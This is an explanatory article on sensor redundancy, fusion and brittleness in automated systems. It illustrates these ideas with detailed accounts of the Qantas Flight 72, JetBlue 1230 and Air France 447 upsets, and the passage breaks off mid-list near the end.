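# Why automated systems fail when sensors disagree or something unforeseen happens

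## How machines combine sensors, and what makes them brittle

An automated system measures its surroundings, estimates what is going on, and acts on that estimate without waiting for a person. This is how an autopilot holds an airliner at its cruising height, a lander fires its braking engines, and a self-driving car brakes for a pedestrian. All of them depend on the estimate being roughly right. It can be wrong because a sensor is faulty. *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust*, a trade-press explainer from Military & Aerospace Electronics, points out that a faulty sensor can keep producing numbers that look legitimate. The estimate can also be wrong when every sensor works, because nobody prepared the software for the scene in front of it. Engineers have had good remedies for single faulty sensors for decades, but they have much less for unforeseen scenes.

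### Brittleness

Brittleness is a property of the whole system, and it can show even when every part works. There may be no failed part to replace, as there is when a bulb burns out. Suppose a car keeps its lane by following the painted lines. It does this almost perfectly until snow covers the paint, and a few metres later it cannot do it at all, although the camera, computer and steering still work.

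David Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, defines brittleness as a rapid fall-off or collapse of performance when events push a system beyond the disturbance and variation it can handle. Because resources are finite, he argues, every system has an envelope, a limited range of conditions in which it copes. A system with what he calls graceful extensibility, the opposite of brittleness, carries on at the edge of its envelope by finding new resources or new ways of working, as a hospital emergency room does after a mass-casualty accident. *Brittle System Analysis* (Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, 1999) had earlier borrowed the word from materials science to describe a similar steep decline in performance once an input exceeds its tolerance or the environment leaves the operating limits.

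In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods argues that systems as designed are more brittle than their owners realise, but fail less often than one would expect because people in various roles notice the shortfalls and fill them. His evidence is a body of case studies, which supports this pattern better than it supports any figure for the size of the effect. If he is right, a machine's good record with people around is weak evidence of how it would perform without them.

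### Several readings of one quantity

The oldest defence against a faulty sensor is redundancy, which means using more than one sensor, computer or method for the same job so that one can fail safely. The system then needs software, which engineers call a voter, to turn the readings into one value.

If three sensors read 2, 2 and 50 and the true value is 2, the average is 18, which is far from the truth, but the middle value is 2. Choosing the middle value is attractive because a single wild reading, however extreme, is always the highest or lowest of the three and so is never chosen. Davis (1987), in *An Analysis of Redundancy Management Algorithms for Asynchronous Fault Tolerant Control Systems*, lists middle-value selection as a common and fast choice, and tested it with other voting methods at NASA in a simulation of a control system with four independent computers.

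Other voters look for agreement first. Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*, use one that checks which readings lie within a set tolerance of each other. If exactly one pair agrees, the output is the midpoint of that pair. If all three agree, or none do, the output is the average. With a tolerance of 1 and a true value of 2, the methods compare like this:

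| Readings | Middle value | Average | Agreeing pair, otherwise average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 50 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| 2, 20, 50 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| 2, 50, 50 | 50 | 34 | 50 |

One bad sensor does no harm in two of the columns, but two bad sensors cause a failure in every column. When the two are wrong in the same way, both voters discard the only correct reading. Bozzano and colleagues saw the benefit of triple sensors in a simulated airliner that had to settle into a climb of 2.5 metres per second. With single sensors, either a slow drift in a reading or ten times the usual noise variance kept the controller from settling in time. With three sensors per quantity and one of each three faulty, it met all its requirements. If more than one of the three is faulty, the fault passes through to the controls. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (2026) likewise says that majority logic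 in general gives the correct output as long as a fault affects no more than one module.

If one sensor reads 2 and another reads 50, at least one is wrong, but the readings don't show which, and their average of 26 is wrong either way. A third reading of 2 identifies the faulty sensor, as long as only one has failed. Davis notes that her four-channel middle-value voter is no longer reliable if two channels have failed and the remaining two drift apart. An industrial controller has the same limit with its processors. In Rockwell Automation's *Output Voting*, the output freezes at its last state when two processors send different commands, but with three processors it follows the two that match.

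Two sensors that disagree can still be useful if the computer has other information to check them against. For example, the vane that measures an aircraft's angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, should move as the nose comes up at takeoff. If one vane moves and the other doesn't, the one that didn't move is suspect. Military & Aerospace Electronics also describes "virtual redundancy", in which software estimates what a sensor should read from other measurements, such as airspeed, attitude and acceleration.

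A voter also needs a rule for how long a discrepancy must last before a channel is rejected. Because real signals are noisy, Davis's middle-value voter rejects a channel only after it has stayed outside the tolerance for 20 cycles, about one second, to avoid discarding a healthy one. Every such rule about size and timing lets some faults through, as happened on Qantas Flight 72 in 2008 with false readings from one of three units.

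### Weighting and gating

Voting suits sensors of the same kind. A car or a robot usually carries different kinds, with different errors, and combines them into one estimate of the state of the world. This is sensor fusion. The simplest form is a weighted average in which the more precise sensor counts for more. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the formula for two readings z₁ and z₂ whose errors have variances v₁ and v₂ (the variance is the average squared error):

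estimate = (z₁v₂ + z₂v₁) / (v₁ + v₂), with variance v₁v₂ / (v₁ + v₂)

Suppose a laser scanner puts an obstacle at 10 metres with variance 1, and a radar puts it at 14 metres with variance 3. The laser gets three quarters of the weight, so the combined estimate is 11 metres, and its variance is 0.75, smaller than that of either sensor. If the radar then fails and reads 50 metres, the estimate jumps to 20 metres but appears just as certain. Its variance is still 0.75, because the formula for variance uses only the precision that the designer assigned to each sensor, not the readings.

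Most fusion software runs some version of the Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from the last one, compares each new reading with the prediction, and corrects the estimate by a weighted amount. The filter needs a separate guard, called gating, which discards any reading that lies too far from the prediction. *FusionCore* (2026), a program that estimates a robot's position and motion, tests a heading by squaring the difference between reading and prediction and dividing by the variance expected for that difference. It rejects anything above 10.83, a threshold that excludes only about one good reading in a thousand if the model is right. If the predicted heading is 90 degrees and the variance is 4, a reading of 95 gives 25/4, or 6.25, and passes. A reading of 100 gives 100/4, or 25, so the filter rejects it and leaves its estimate unchanged.

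The gate compares each reading only with the model's prediction, so it depends on the model being right. If the robot has skidded and is actually pointing at 100 degrees, the gate rejects the correct reading and the filter keeps the wrong estimate. The filter's uncertainty grows with every step that passes without a correction, so the gate gradually widens, but at a rate the designer chose beforehand. Gating also makes the filter's checks on its own performance look better than they should. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) proves that, for readings that pass a gate, the differences from the predictions have a smaller spread than the theory assumes, even when every other assumption holds.

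A gentler method is to reduce a suspect sensor's weight. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a camera's readings begin to fail the gate during a rainstorm. The software raises the camera's assumed variance and relies more on radar, then restores the camera's weight when the rain clears.

### Failures that share a cause

Both voting and weighting usually assume that failures are independent, meaning that one sensor's failure doesn't make another's more likely. A made-up example shows how much this assumption matters. If each of three sensors fails on one flight in a thousand, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three flights in a million. But if one in twenty of each sensor's failures comes from something that disables all three at once, that happens on 50 flights in a million, about 17 times as often. Adding a fourth sensor of the same kind would not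 reduce that figure.

This is a common-cause failure, in which several redundant parts fail together for the same reason. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* lists vibration, temperature, contaminants, miscalibration and bad maintenance among the usual reasons. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) summarises 2,197 such events recorded by nuclear regulators. In many of them the parts lost only some of their performance, but in 173 every redundant component failed at once. Sensors that measure liquid levels account for 178 of the events and ten of the complete failures. Digital control equipment accounts for only ten events, but five of them were complete failures, which is about what one would expect where each copy runs the same program. Complete failures came mainly from human actions in design or operation,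 and less from manufacturing defects, and adding a second copy of a part does not correct a mistake in its design.

A fused estimate is overconfident when its sensors share a hidden source of error. Two independent sensors, each with a variance of 4, give a combined variance of 2. If both pass on the same error, the true variance is still 4, but the filter calculates 2 because it has in effect counted one piece of evidence twice. Gammelli and colleagues describe a cautious alternative called covariance intersection, which assumes nothing about how the two errors are related. It gives 4 in this example, but loses some precision when the sensors really are independent.

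### Correct readings of an unforeseen situation

When sensors conflict in a familiar situation, designers know what kind of problem they face. If an aircraft's airspeed readings differ, some of them must be wrong, and more sensors or a better comparison can help. Neither helps when the readings are correct but nobody planned for the situation. If three cameras all correctly show a flooded road, a voter has no discrepancy to resolve, and the system still lacks a suitable response. The two problems can also overlap, because designers may not have foreseen a particular pattern of conflicting readings.

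Hand-written software is brittle because it relies on conditions that the programmer took for granted. For example, a car may follow the rule that it stops at a stop sign and then proceeds when the way is clear. This works at ordinary junctions but is wrong at roadworks where a worker holds the sign, because there the car must wait until the worker turns it round to "slow". Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, gives this example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. *DUCTILE* (2026), which deals with software for engineering design, likewise blames the brittleness of scripted workflows on predefined assumptions that stop holding. It adds that engineers find the resulting failures hard to diagnose, even though anyone can read the rules.

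A trained model learns statistical regularities from a large number of examples instead of following a list of rules. An input unlike those examples is called out-of-distribution. Koopman gives the example of a model whose training data fall into two groups, dry roads and wet roads. A damp road lies between the groups, and the model may treat it as entirely dry or entirely wet. A frozen road is far from both, so the training data give no basis for any response. His team once tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

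Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing from the training data or scarce in it, however common it is on the street, so a person in a yellow raincoat can be one. Ordinary objects can also form an edge case when their combination changes what the car should do, as with a pole, a pedestrian and a stop sign. Developers can collect more examples, but Gammelli and colleagues accept that nobody can specify in advance every situation a robot will meet in open surroundings.

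The harder problem is that a trained model often gives no sign that it has met something its training didn't cover. A classifier with only the categories "dry" and "wet" will label a frozen road as one or the other, and may give that label a high confidence score. Koopman considers this overconfidence a huge technical challenge that is far from solved.

### Limits and fallbacks

Designers can reduce surprises by restricting where a machine works. The operational design domain of an automated vehicle is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which its makers intend it to operate. A company might allow its cars on city streets in dry weather and keep them off frozen ones. This rules out whole classes of problems, but the road worker with the sign may still be standing on a permitted street on a sunny day, and the car has to detect when conditions change during a trip.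 The limits on paper also may not match the point where performance declines. Woods describes that boundary as moving and uncertain, and people's estimates of it as overconfident.

Designers usually provide one of three fallbacks for when a system can no longer rely on its own estimate. The first is to stop the machine. When all three processors in Rockwell's controller differ, it holds the last output for a limited period and then shuts down. Stopping suits a factory and often a car, but hardly an aircraft in flight. The second is to switch off the affected function and leave the rest running, which is safe if the machine can manage without that function or someone else takes it over. The third is to hand control, or a single decision, to a human, who may have little idea of what has happened. Koopman estimates that a remote assistant for a robotaxi may need tens of seconds or longer to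 understand a complicated scene, while traffic continues around the car.

Each fallback also needs a trigger, such as a failed vote, a string of rejected readings or a low confidence score. A model that classifies a frozen road as dry with high confidence sets off none of these triggers.

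## Qantas Flight 72: one faulty unit out of three gets past the check

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth pitched its nose down twice without any command from the pilots. One of the three units that supply its flight data had failed, but the other two worked normally for the whole flight. Under ordinary voting, two good readings out of three should have been enough. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated for three years, and its report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the failure of this check to a gap in the software that lasted a fraction of a second.

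### The flight

Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet in clear, calm weather with 303 passengers and 12 crew. At 12:40 local time, one data unit began sending wrong values at irregular intervals. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later. The pilots heard stall and overspeed warnings, which contradict each other, and caution messages appeared faster than they could deal with them. The captain's airspeed and altitude displays fluctuated, so he flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display, which were steady.

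Two minutes after the first wrong value, the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below level. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but for about two seconds this had no effect. The aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds, and the first moments of the dive threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, this time by 3.5 degrees, and lost 400 feet. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first upset. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers had been seated with their seat belts undone.

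### How the computers chose an angle

The A330's flight control computers can lower the nose without pilot input to prevent a stall when the angle of attack becomes too large. Each computer receives three readings of the angle, one from each data unit, and each unit uses its own vane on the fuselage.

For most measurements, the computers used the middle of the three values. Airbus made an exception for the angle of attack because of where the vanes are. Vane 1 is on the left side of the fuselage, and vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, the two vanes on the right can both be wrong by a similar amount. For example, if the true angle were 3 degrees and the vanes read 3, 6 and 6.2, the middle value would be 6, and a check against it would reject vane 1, the only one that was right.

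The designers therefore used the average of readings 1 and 2, one from each side of the aircraft, and kept reading 3 for comparison. An average lets a wild reading through, so it needed guards around it. The procedure worked like this:

1. The computer reads all three angles 25 times a second and finds the middle one.
2. If any reading stays too far from the middle value for more than one second, the computer ignores air data from that unit for the rest of the flight.
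3. While readings 1 and 2 are both close to the middle value, the computer uses their average and limits how fast the result may change.
4. If reading 1 or 2 strays too far, even for an instant, the computer holds the last good result for 1.2 seconds and ignores the current readings.
5. When the 1.2 seconds are up, the computer averages readings 1 and 2 as they are at that moment. For this one sample it makes no comparison with the middle value and sets no limit on the jump. It then returns to step 3.

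The two time limits work when a unit breaks and stays broken. The computer rejects the unit after one second, so when the hold ends 0.2 seconds later, it can safely average the other two. A single short spike is also harmless because it is over before the hold ends. But the procedure fails if a reading goes wrong, recovers within a second, and is wrong again just as the hold ends, so an intermittent fault is more dangerous with this software than a complete failure.

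Airbus reproduced the first upset in a simulation with spikes of 50.6 degrees and a healthy reading of 2.3 degrees. If reading 3 was also 2.3, the sequence runs as follows:

| Time from start of first spike | Reading 1 | Readings 2 and 3 | What the computer does | Angle used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.3° | 2.3° | Averages readings 1 and 2 | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | Finds reading 1 too far from the middle value and starts the hold | 2.3° |
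| Less than 1 second | 2.3° | 2.3° | Continues the hold | 2.3° |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | Averages readings 1 and 2 without a comparison | about 26.5° |
| About 1.6 seconds | 2.3° | 2.3° | Averages readings 1 and 2, but limits the rate of change | falls gradually from 26.5° |

The middle value would have been 2.3 degrees in every row. The computer instead used 26.5 degrees and calculated that the aircraft was about to stall. Two protective functions responded together. The one that prevents stalls moved the elevators (the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down) by 4 degrees, and the one that counters the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed added 6 degrees.

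The simulation matched the recorded elevator movement when the second spike lasted about 0.4 seconds past the end of the hold. The protective functions stayed active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's sidestick could not affect the pitch. Most of the delay came from the limit on the rate of change, which was meant to keep sudden errors out but also slowed the return to the correct angle once an error got in.

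An even larger spike would have done less harm, because the stall protection switches off when its input exceeds 30 degrees. With the other reading at 2.3 degrees, a spike of more than 57.7 degrees would have switched it off, leaving only the 6 degrees from the other function.

The second dive required a more complicated pattern of at least four spikes and two holds. Partway through, the accumulated faults made the system drop to a simpler mode without stall protection, so this dive was gentler than the first.

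The aircraft's redundant computers did not help either. It had three primary flight control computers, each with two channels that did the same calculation and compared results. Different teams had written the software for the two channels, so that a programming mistake in one would be unlikely to appear in the other. But both teams worked from the same specification, which contained the mistake. The channels did register a discrepancy during the dive, but only because they sampled the readings at slightly different moments. This caused the system to transfer control of the elevators to another computer, which used the same procedure for the angle of attack.

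### An altitude labelled as an angle

The unit sends each measurement as a string of 32 bits (binary digits). Eight of them label the type of measurement, and up to 19 hold its value. The investigators concluded that the wrong readings arose because unit 1's processor had sometimes joined the value of one measurement to the label of another. The vane was not faulty, and the angle from unit 1 was correct between the spikes.

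The angle of 50.625 degrees fits this explanation. In binary, an altitude of 37,000 feet includes bits worth 32,768 and 4,096 feet. In an angle of attack, the bits in the same two positions are worth 45 and 5.625 degrees, which add up to 50.625. The remaining 136 feet fall in smaller positions that the flight recorder did not store for the angle. Later, as the aircraft descended through 12,492 feet, the device recorded a spike of 16.875 degrees, which is exactly what the same conversion gives.

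The evidence is strongest for another measurement, the Mach number, which is the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. The aircraft was cruising at Mach 0.82, but most of the spikes read 0.128, the value that 37,000 feet produces when it is labelled as a Mach number. In total, 88% of the Mach spikes matched the altitude at the same moment. The angle-of-attack spikes matched altitude less closely because some repeated an old value after the altitude had changed. The ATSB therefore treats altitude as a possible source of the bad angles, and is more confident that the fault arose where the processor stored and packaged its data.

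Nobody has established what set off the fault. The same unit had failed in the same way in 2006, and another Qantas unit did so in December 2008. Northrop Grumman had built more than 8,000 units of this model, so two failures in one of them suggest a hardware weakness that few others shared. The investigators judged it unlikely that the trigger was a software bug, corrupted software, vibration, temperature or radio interference.

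The investigators could not determine whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip. Such particles are always present at cruising altitude, and their level that day was normal. The two units that failed lacked the memory error correction that Northrop Grumman added to later units. In a 2005 test, bombarding the same model with neutrons disrupted its operation but did not produce data spikes. Experts advised the ATSB to test the two failed units with a wider range of neutron energies. Airbus and Northrop Grumman did not think this was worthwhile, partly because more common faults might have stopped the unit before the rare one appeared.

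### Why the self-tests missed it

Northrop Grumman had estimated that the unit's self-tests would detect 98.5% of failures in its processor module. Several of these tests looked at the angle of attack or at the unit's output, but none was suited to this fault:

- A range check rejected impossible values, but it ran before the processor attached the labels. It would have passed the spikes anyway, because it allowed angles from -40 to +90 degrees.
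- In another test, the unit sent out a dummy value and read it back. This tested the transmitters, and could not show whether a real value had the right label.
- A third test compared the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch in level flight. It needed data from the unit's inertial half, which measures motion and attitude, and the unit had already marked those data as invalid. Even a failed test would only have sent a message to the maintenance system.
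- The units compared their angles with one another only during takeoff.

As a result, the unit marked its inertial data as invalid but continued to send its air data, including the angle of attack, as valid. The pilots saw a fault message about the inertial half. They could have prevented the first dive only by switching off the air-data half, but no message or procedure included that step.

### Why the reviews missed the flaw

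Airbus introduced the flaw while fixing an earlier one. The A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, originally used the A320's procedure, which had no 1.2-second hold. In December 1991, on an A340 test flight, vanes 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong at the same time, and the computer rejected vane 1, which was right. Airbus then redesigned the procedure and added the hold. Its engineers considered 1.2 seconds the longest time the aircraft could safely rely on an old angle during a manoeuvre, so they made the computer take a fresh reading before it could start another hold, which produced the unguarded sample.

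The new version went through safety assessment, simulation and testing. The assessment showed that a falsely high angle could cause a nose-down command the crew could not counteract. The only cause it identified was two data units giving wrong angles at the same time, with an estimated probability of less than one in a billion flight hours. Airbus also considered failures of single units, including drifting readings and spikes, and concluded that none could cause such a dive.

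That conclusion depended on what the engineers expected a failing unit to do. Northrop Grumman had examined how each component of its unit might fail, and had not identified a long run of spikes as a possible result. Airbus knew that spikes occurred, but in its experience a flight had very few, if any. The tests covered the problem from the 1991 flight and known kinds of failure, and checked that the change had not broken something else. With so many possible inputs, the engineers would have had little reason to try two spikes 1.2 seconds apart unless they already suspected a problem.

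Regulators were unlikely to catch it either. The European Aviation Safety Agency told investigators that a certifying authority would not generally look closely at this type of change and would normally see only the final design. The finished safety assessment for the flight control system was more than 2,000 pages long.

The ATSB thinks engineers would probably have found the flaw by starting from the procedure itself and examining what every type of input would do in each of its modes, especially when it changed from one mode to another. That is impractical for a whole flight control system but feasible for a procedure this small. Nearly 20 years later, the investigators could not determine how far Airbus had done this. They doubted that the automated safety analysis available in 2011 would have helped, because it too began with known types of failure.

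Several simple additions to the software would have prevented the dive, such as a limit on how fast each separate reading could change. But every addition makes software more complicated and can introduce new mistakes, as the hold did, so engineers need a reason to make one, and in 1992 they did not know of any.

### Within the permitted probability

Aviation rules allow for some dangerous failures. The European rules under which Airbus certified the A330 require failures to be rarer the more harm they could do. A catastrophic failure, one that could destroy the aircraft or kill people, must be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. The limit for a hazardous failure, which could seriously injure or kill a relatively small proportion of those on board, is one in 10 million flight hours.

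The ATSB classed the dive as hazardous rather than more severe because a much worse outcome was very unlikely. The elevators had already moved almost as far as the two protective functions could move them. Near the ground, one of these functions was unavailable and the other responded only after a delay. In simulations just above 500 feet, where that delay did not apply, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did nothing.

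By the end of 2009 the A330 and A340 had flown more than 28 million hours with one upset of this kind, or about 3.6 per 100 million hours. The limit is ten per 100 million hours, so the flaw that injured 119 people caused upsets at a permitted rate.

However, a single event is weak evidence for a rate. A standard 95% confidence interval for one event in 28 million hours runs from about one in 1.1 billion hours to one in 5 million, and the upper end is twice the limit. This particular fault could also affect only the aircraft with Northrop Grumman's units, which were about 44% of the fleet at the end of 2008. If those aircraft flew 44% of the hours, their rate was about one event in 12 million hours, close to the limit.

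Airbus had set a stricter target for this failure, one in a billion hours, and had concluded that the design met it. The observed rate is about 36 times that target. The calculation may have been sound for two units failing together, but it left out the possibility of one unit failing in a way nobody had listed. Any such calculation has this weakness, because it includes only the scenarios on the list.

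The data unit met its requirements too. Northrop Grumman's model had failed this way three times in more than 128 million hours of operation, or about once every 43 million hours. The specification allowed undetected failures, all kinds combined, up to about once every 33,000 hours, because the aircraft had three units and computers that were supposed to compare them and filter out bad data.

The failure was very rare, but one of the three known cases led to an upset. In the other two, the spikes continued for about 30 minutes in 2006 without affecting the aircraft's path, and the crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds in December 2008.

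### The redesign

The crew in December 2008 could respond quickly because Airbus had issued a new procedure eight days after the Flight 72 accident. It told pilots to switch off both halves of a unit if they saw the fault message about its inertial half. This protected the aircraft while Airbus changed the software, but it relied on the crew to act before a badly timed pair of spikes arrived, and the Flight 72 crew would have had two minutes to do so.

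The new software still uses the average of readings 1 and 2, so the reason for avoiding the middle value still applies. According to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, a record of the corrective action, Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold and added further checks on whether the three readings agree. The computers also monitor each reading for oscillation and reject the unit for the rest of the flight if they find a problem. They therefore now reject a unit that repeatedly goes wrong and recovers, even if each error lasts less than a second.

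Qantas had the new software on all its A330s by November 2009. Airbus also reviewed how its computers handled other measurements and found some weaknesses with repeated spikes, but these mattered only when one of the three units was already out of use.

Northrop Grumman had more difficulty with the unit itself, because it did not know what had caused the fault. It tried adding a check that compared the data the unit should have sent with the data it did send. This would have addressed the mislabelling directly, but it slowed down other urgent tasks. Northrop Grumman instead made the existing test with the dummy value more sensitive, so that the affected half of the unit would shut down after fewer failed transmissions.

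### The JetBlue upset of 2025

On 30 October 2025 another Airbus, an A320 operating JetBlue Flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark, pitched down without a command. This time the suspected fault was in a flight control computer. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* summarises the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which says the aircraft lost about 100 feet in smooth air and 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries. The autopilot remained on and corrected the dive. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), reports that the dive lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred as one elevator and aileron computer took over from another.

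Airbus reported that a version of this computer was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran the L104 software standard. It warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. On 28 November 2025 the European regulator ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight with passengers, and the US regulator issued its own order. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that Airbus counted about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft, of which fewer than 100 were still waiting for the work three days later. The fix was to reinstall the previous software, L103+.

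Radiation can flip a single bit in a computer from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, which engineers call a bit flip or single event upset. If this happened to the bit worth 45 degrees in an angle of attack of 2.3 degrees, the stored value would become 47.3 degrees.

Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains how aircraft designers usually guard against bit flips caused by particles. Error-correcting memory repairs many flips, but it does not protect the small stores of data inside the processor. The main defence is redundancy. In triple modular redundancy, for example, three channels do the same calculation and a voter compares the results. A particle normally disturbs only one channel, so the other two outvote it.

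Software can also protect important values individually. Dewi Daniels, a safety engineer who worked on the Airbus A380's landing gear software, says his team stored three copies of each critical value, one with every bit reversed. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could detect the damage and restore the value from the others.

Given these defences, it is odd that a software update should make an aircraft sensitive to radiation. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channel or channels did not cross-check, and that the software did too little to protect that function's data. Airbus confirmed neither point in the statements that accompanied the recall. If he is right, the update left a gap in the redundancy, much as the redesign of 1991 and 1992 did on the A330, and the particle did its damage there.

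Airlines' return to L103+ removed a suspected weakness, but it does not prove that radiation caused this dive. In its preliminary analysis, Airbus called intense solar radiation only a possible cause. The NTSB was still investigating when Daniels published his article in May 2026.

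## Air France Flight 447: three speed sensors fail together and the crew takes over

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled near 38,000 feet and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked its three speed sensors within seconds of one another. The aircraft's computers detected the fault, unlike those on Qantas Flight 72, which had let false readings through. The autopilot switched off, and two co-pilots had to fly the aircraft themselves. All three speed displays were correct again about a minute later, but by then the aircraft was entering the stall. Searchers took two years to find the flight recorders, 3,900 metres down. The BEA's *Final Report* (2012) uses their data to reconstruct the flight almost second by second.

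### How ice blocks a speed sensor

A pitot probe is a tube that faces forward into the airflow. Air rams into it and raises the pressure inside, which engineers call the total pressure. Other sensors measure the static pressure, which is the pressure of the surrounding air. The faster the aircraft flies, the further apart the two pressures are. Below the speed of sound, they are related like this:

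total pressure / static pressure = (1 + 0.2M²)^3.5

M is the Mach number. At Mach 0.8 the ratio is about 1.52. If an obstruction in the tube lowers the ratio to 1.06, the formula gives Mach 0.3, although the aircraft hasn't slowed down.

An electric heater protects each probe from ice, and small holes drain the water. Ice crystals at high altitude bounce off the outside of the probe, so no ice is visible there, but some enter the tube. If they arrive faster than the heater can melt them, they pile up inside, and the measured total pressure falls towards the static pressure. The blockage usually clears by itself after a minute or two and leaves no damage.

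The aircraft's computers use the Mach number to calculate several other values, so one bad pressure makes them all wrong. The BEA gives an example for an A330 at 35,000 feet:

| Quantity | True value | Value calculated with a blocked probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Altitude | 35,000 feet | about 34,700 feet |
| Airspeed on the pilots' displays | 272 knots | 97 knots |
| Air temperature | -54°C | -31°C |
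| True airspeed | 461 knots | 182 knots |
| Wind | 30-knot headwind | 249-knot tailwind |

The impossible wind appears because the inertial sensors, which don't depend on the probes, still measure the correct ground speed, 431 knots. The computer subtracts an airspeed of 182 knots and treats the remaining 249 knots as tailwind. A tailwind that strong, arriving within seconds, is good evidence that the airspeed is wrong. The investigators later calculated Flight 447's Mach number from its ground speed, the wind and the temperature, and the result agreed well with the recorded value. Software could make a similar estimate in flight, but it would need a wind measurement from before the blockage, and the wind can change quickly near a storm.

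### Three probes in the same cloud

The A330 had three pitot probes, each with its own heating controller and each supplying its own air-data computer. Investigators found no fault in any of the controllers. Separate equipment protects against a broken heater or a faulty computer, but does much less against a cloud with more ice crystals than the probes can clear, because all three probes fly through it together.

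Suppose each probe fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail on the same flight is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

Now suppose that one failure in ten comes from something that blocks all three probes at once. The chance becomes

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000

The triple failure is now 100,000 times as likely, even though each probe is as reliable as before. To limit shared failures to one flight in a billion, the designers would have to ensure that at most one probe failure in a million was shared. These figures are made up, but they show why engineers improving such a system should usually look for shared causes before buying more reliable probes.

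Voting also fails when sensors share a fault, because two blocked probes that give similar low speeds outvote a correct one. The flight control computers normally used the middle of the three speeds. If one speed differed too much from the others, the computers rejected it and averaged the other two. If those two then disagreed, the computers rejected both. A separate check, which can catch two probes that block together, was triggered if the speed the computers were using fell by more than 30 knots in one second.

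On Flight 447, the speed readings from the first two probes dropped sharply within about a second and a half of each other. The computers monitored the probes as intended, and the flight controls switched to a mode that relies less on airspeed. The third probe's reading first fell about two seconds later.

Speed sensors can agree again before they have recovered. On two other flights that the BEA studied, pilots switched the autopilot back on when two speed readings matched, but both readings were wrong.

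### The last four minutes

The captain had gone to rest at about 02:02 UTC. The co-pilot at the controls had 2,936 hours of flying experience, and the other co-pilot had 6,547. The aircraft was flying at night, in cloud and light turbulence. The autopilot had been on since about four minutes after take-off.

At 2 h 10 min 05 the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also changed from normal law to alternate law. These laws are sets of rules for converting the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Normal law prevents a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, while alternate law provides only a stall warning. In the version that applied here, the stick also acted more directly on the ailerons, so the aircraft responded differently when the pilot tried to level the wings.

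He had to do that at once, because a gust had rolled the aircraft to the right. He moved the stick rapidly from side to side, almost as far as it would go, and pulled it back. Within ten seconds, the nose rose from its cruise angle of about 2.5 degrees to 11 degrees. At 2 h 10 min 16, the other pilot said they had lost the speed readings. He then saw that they were climbing and told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. When the left-hand speed display recovered at 2 h 10 min 36, it read 223 knots, about 50 less than before the climb.

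At 2 h 10 min 51, near 37,500 feet, the stall warning began to sound continuously. In a stall, the angle of attack is too large for air to flow smoothly over the wing, which loses lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling back. About 15 seconds later, all three speed displays showed 185 knots, which was correct. The aircraft reached 38,000 feet with an angle of attack of 16 degrees and then began to fall. Meanwhile, the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, had started to move to a steep nose-up setting, where it stayed until the end of the flight.

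The captain returned at about 2 h 11 min 42. The aircraft was falling through 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet per minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The pilot flying pushed the stick forward about half a minute later, but not for long enough. The aircraft hit the sea at 2 h 14 min 28 with its nose still 16 degrees up.

The sensor failure alone would not have caused the stall. The BEA simulated the flight until 2 h 10 min 54 and found that, if the pilot had not touched the stick, the aircraft would have rolled gradually but changed little in pitch or altitude.

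Why he pulled back, and kept pulling, is much less certain. Lacagnina (2012), in *Sustained Stall*, a summary of the investigation for the Flight Safety Foundation, lists several explanations from the report:

- The sudden disconnection startled him. This may account for the first pull, but the investigators did not think it accounted for his persistence.
- The flight director, a pair of bars that guide the pilot's steering, may have told him to raise the nose. The bars vanished when the speeds disagreed and came back when two of them matched. The checklist for unreliable airspeed tells pilots to switch them off, but neither pilot called for it.
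- He may have taken the shaking and noise of the stall for signs of flying too fast. He later reduced thrust to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes.
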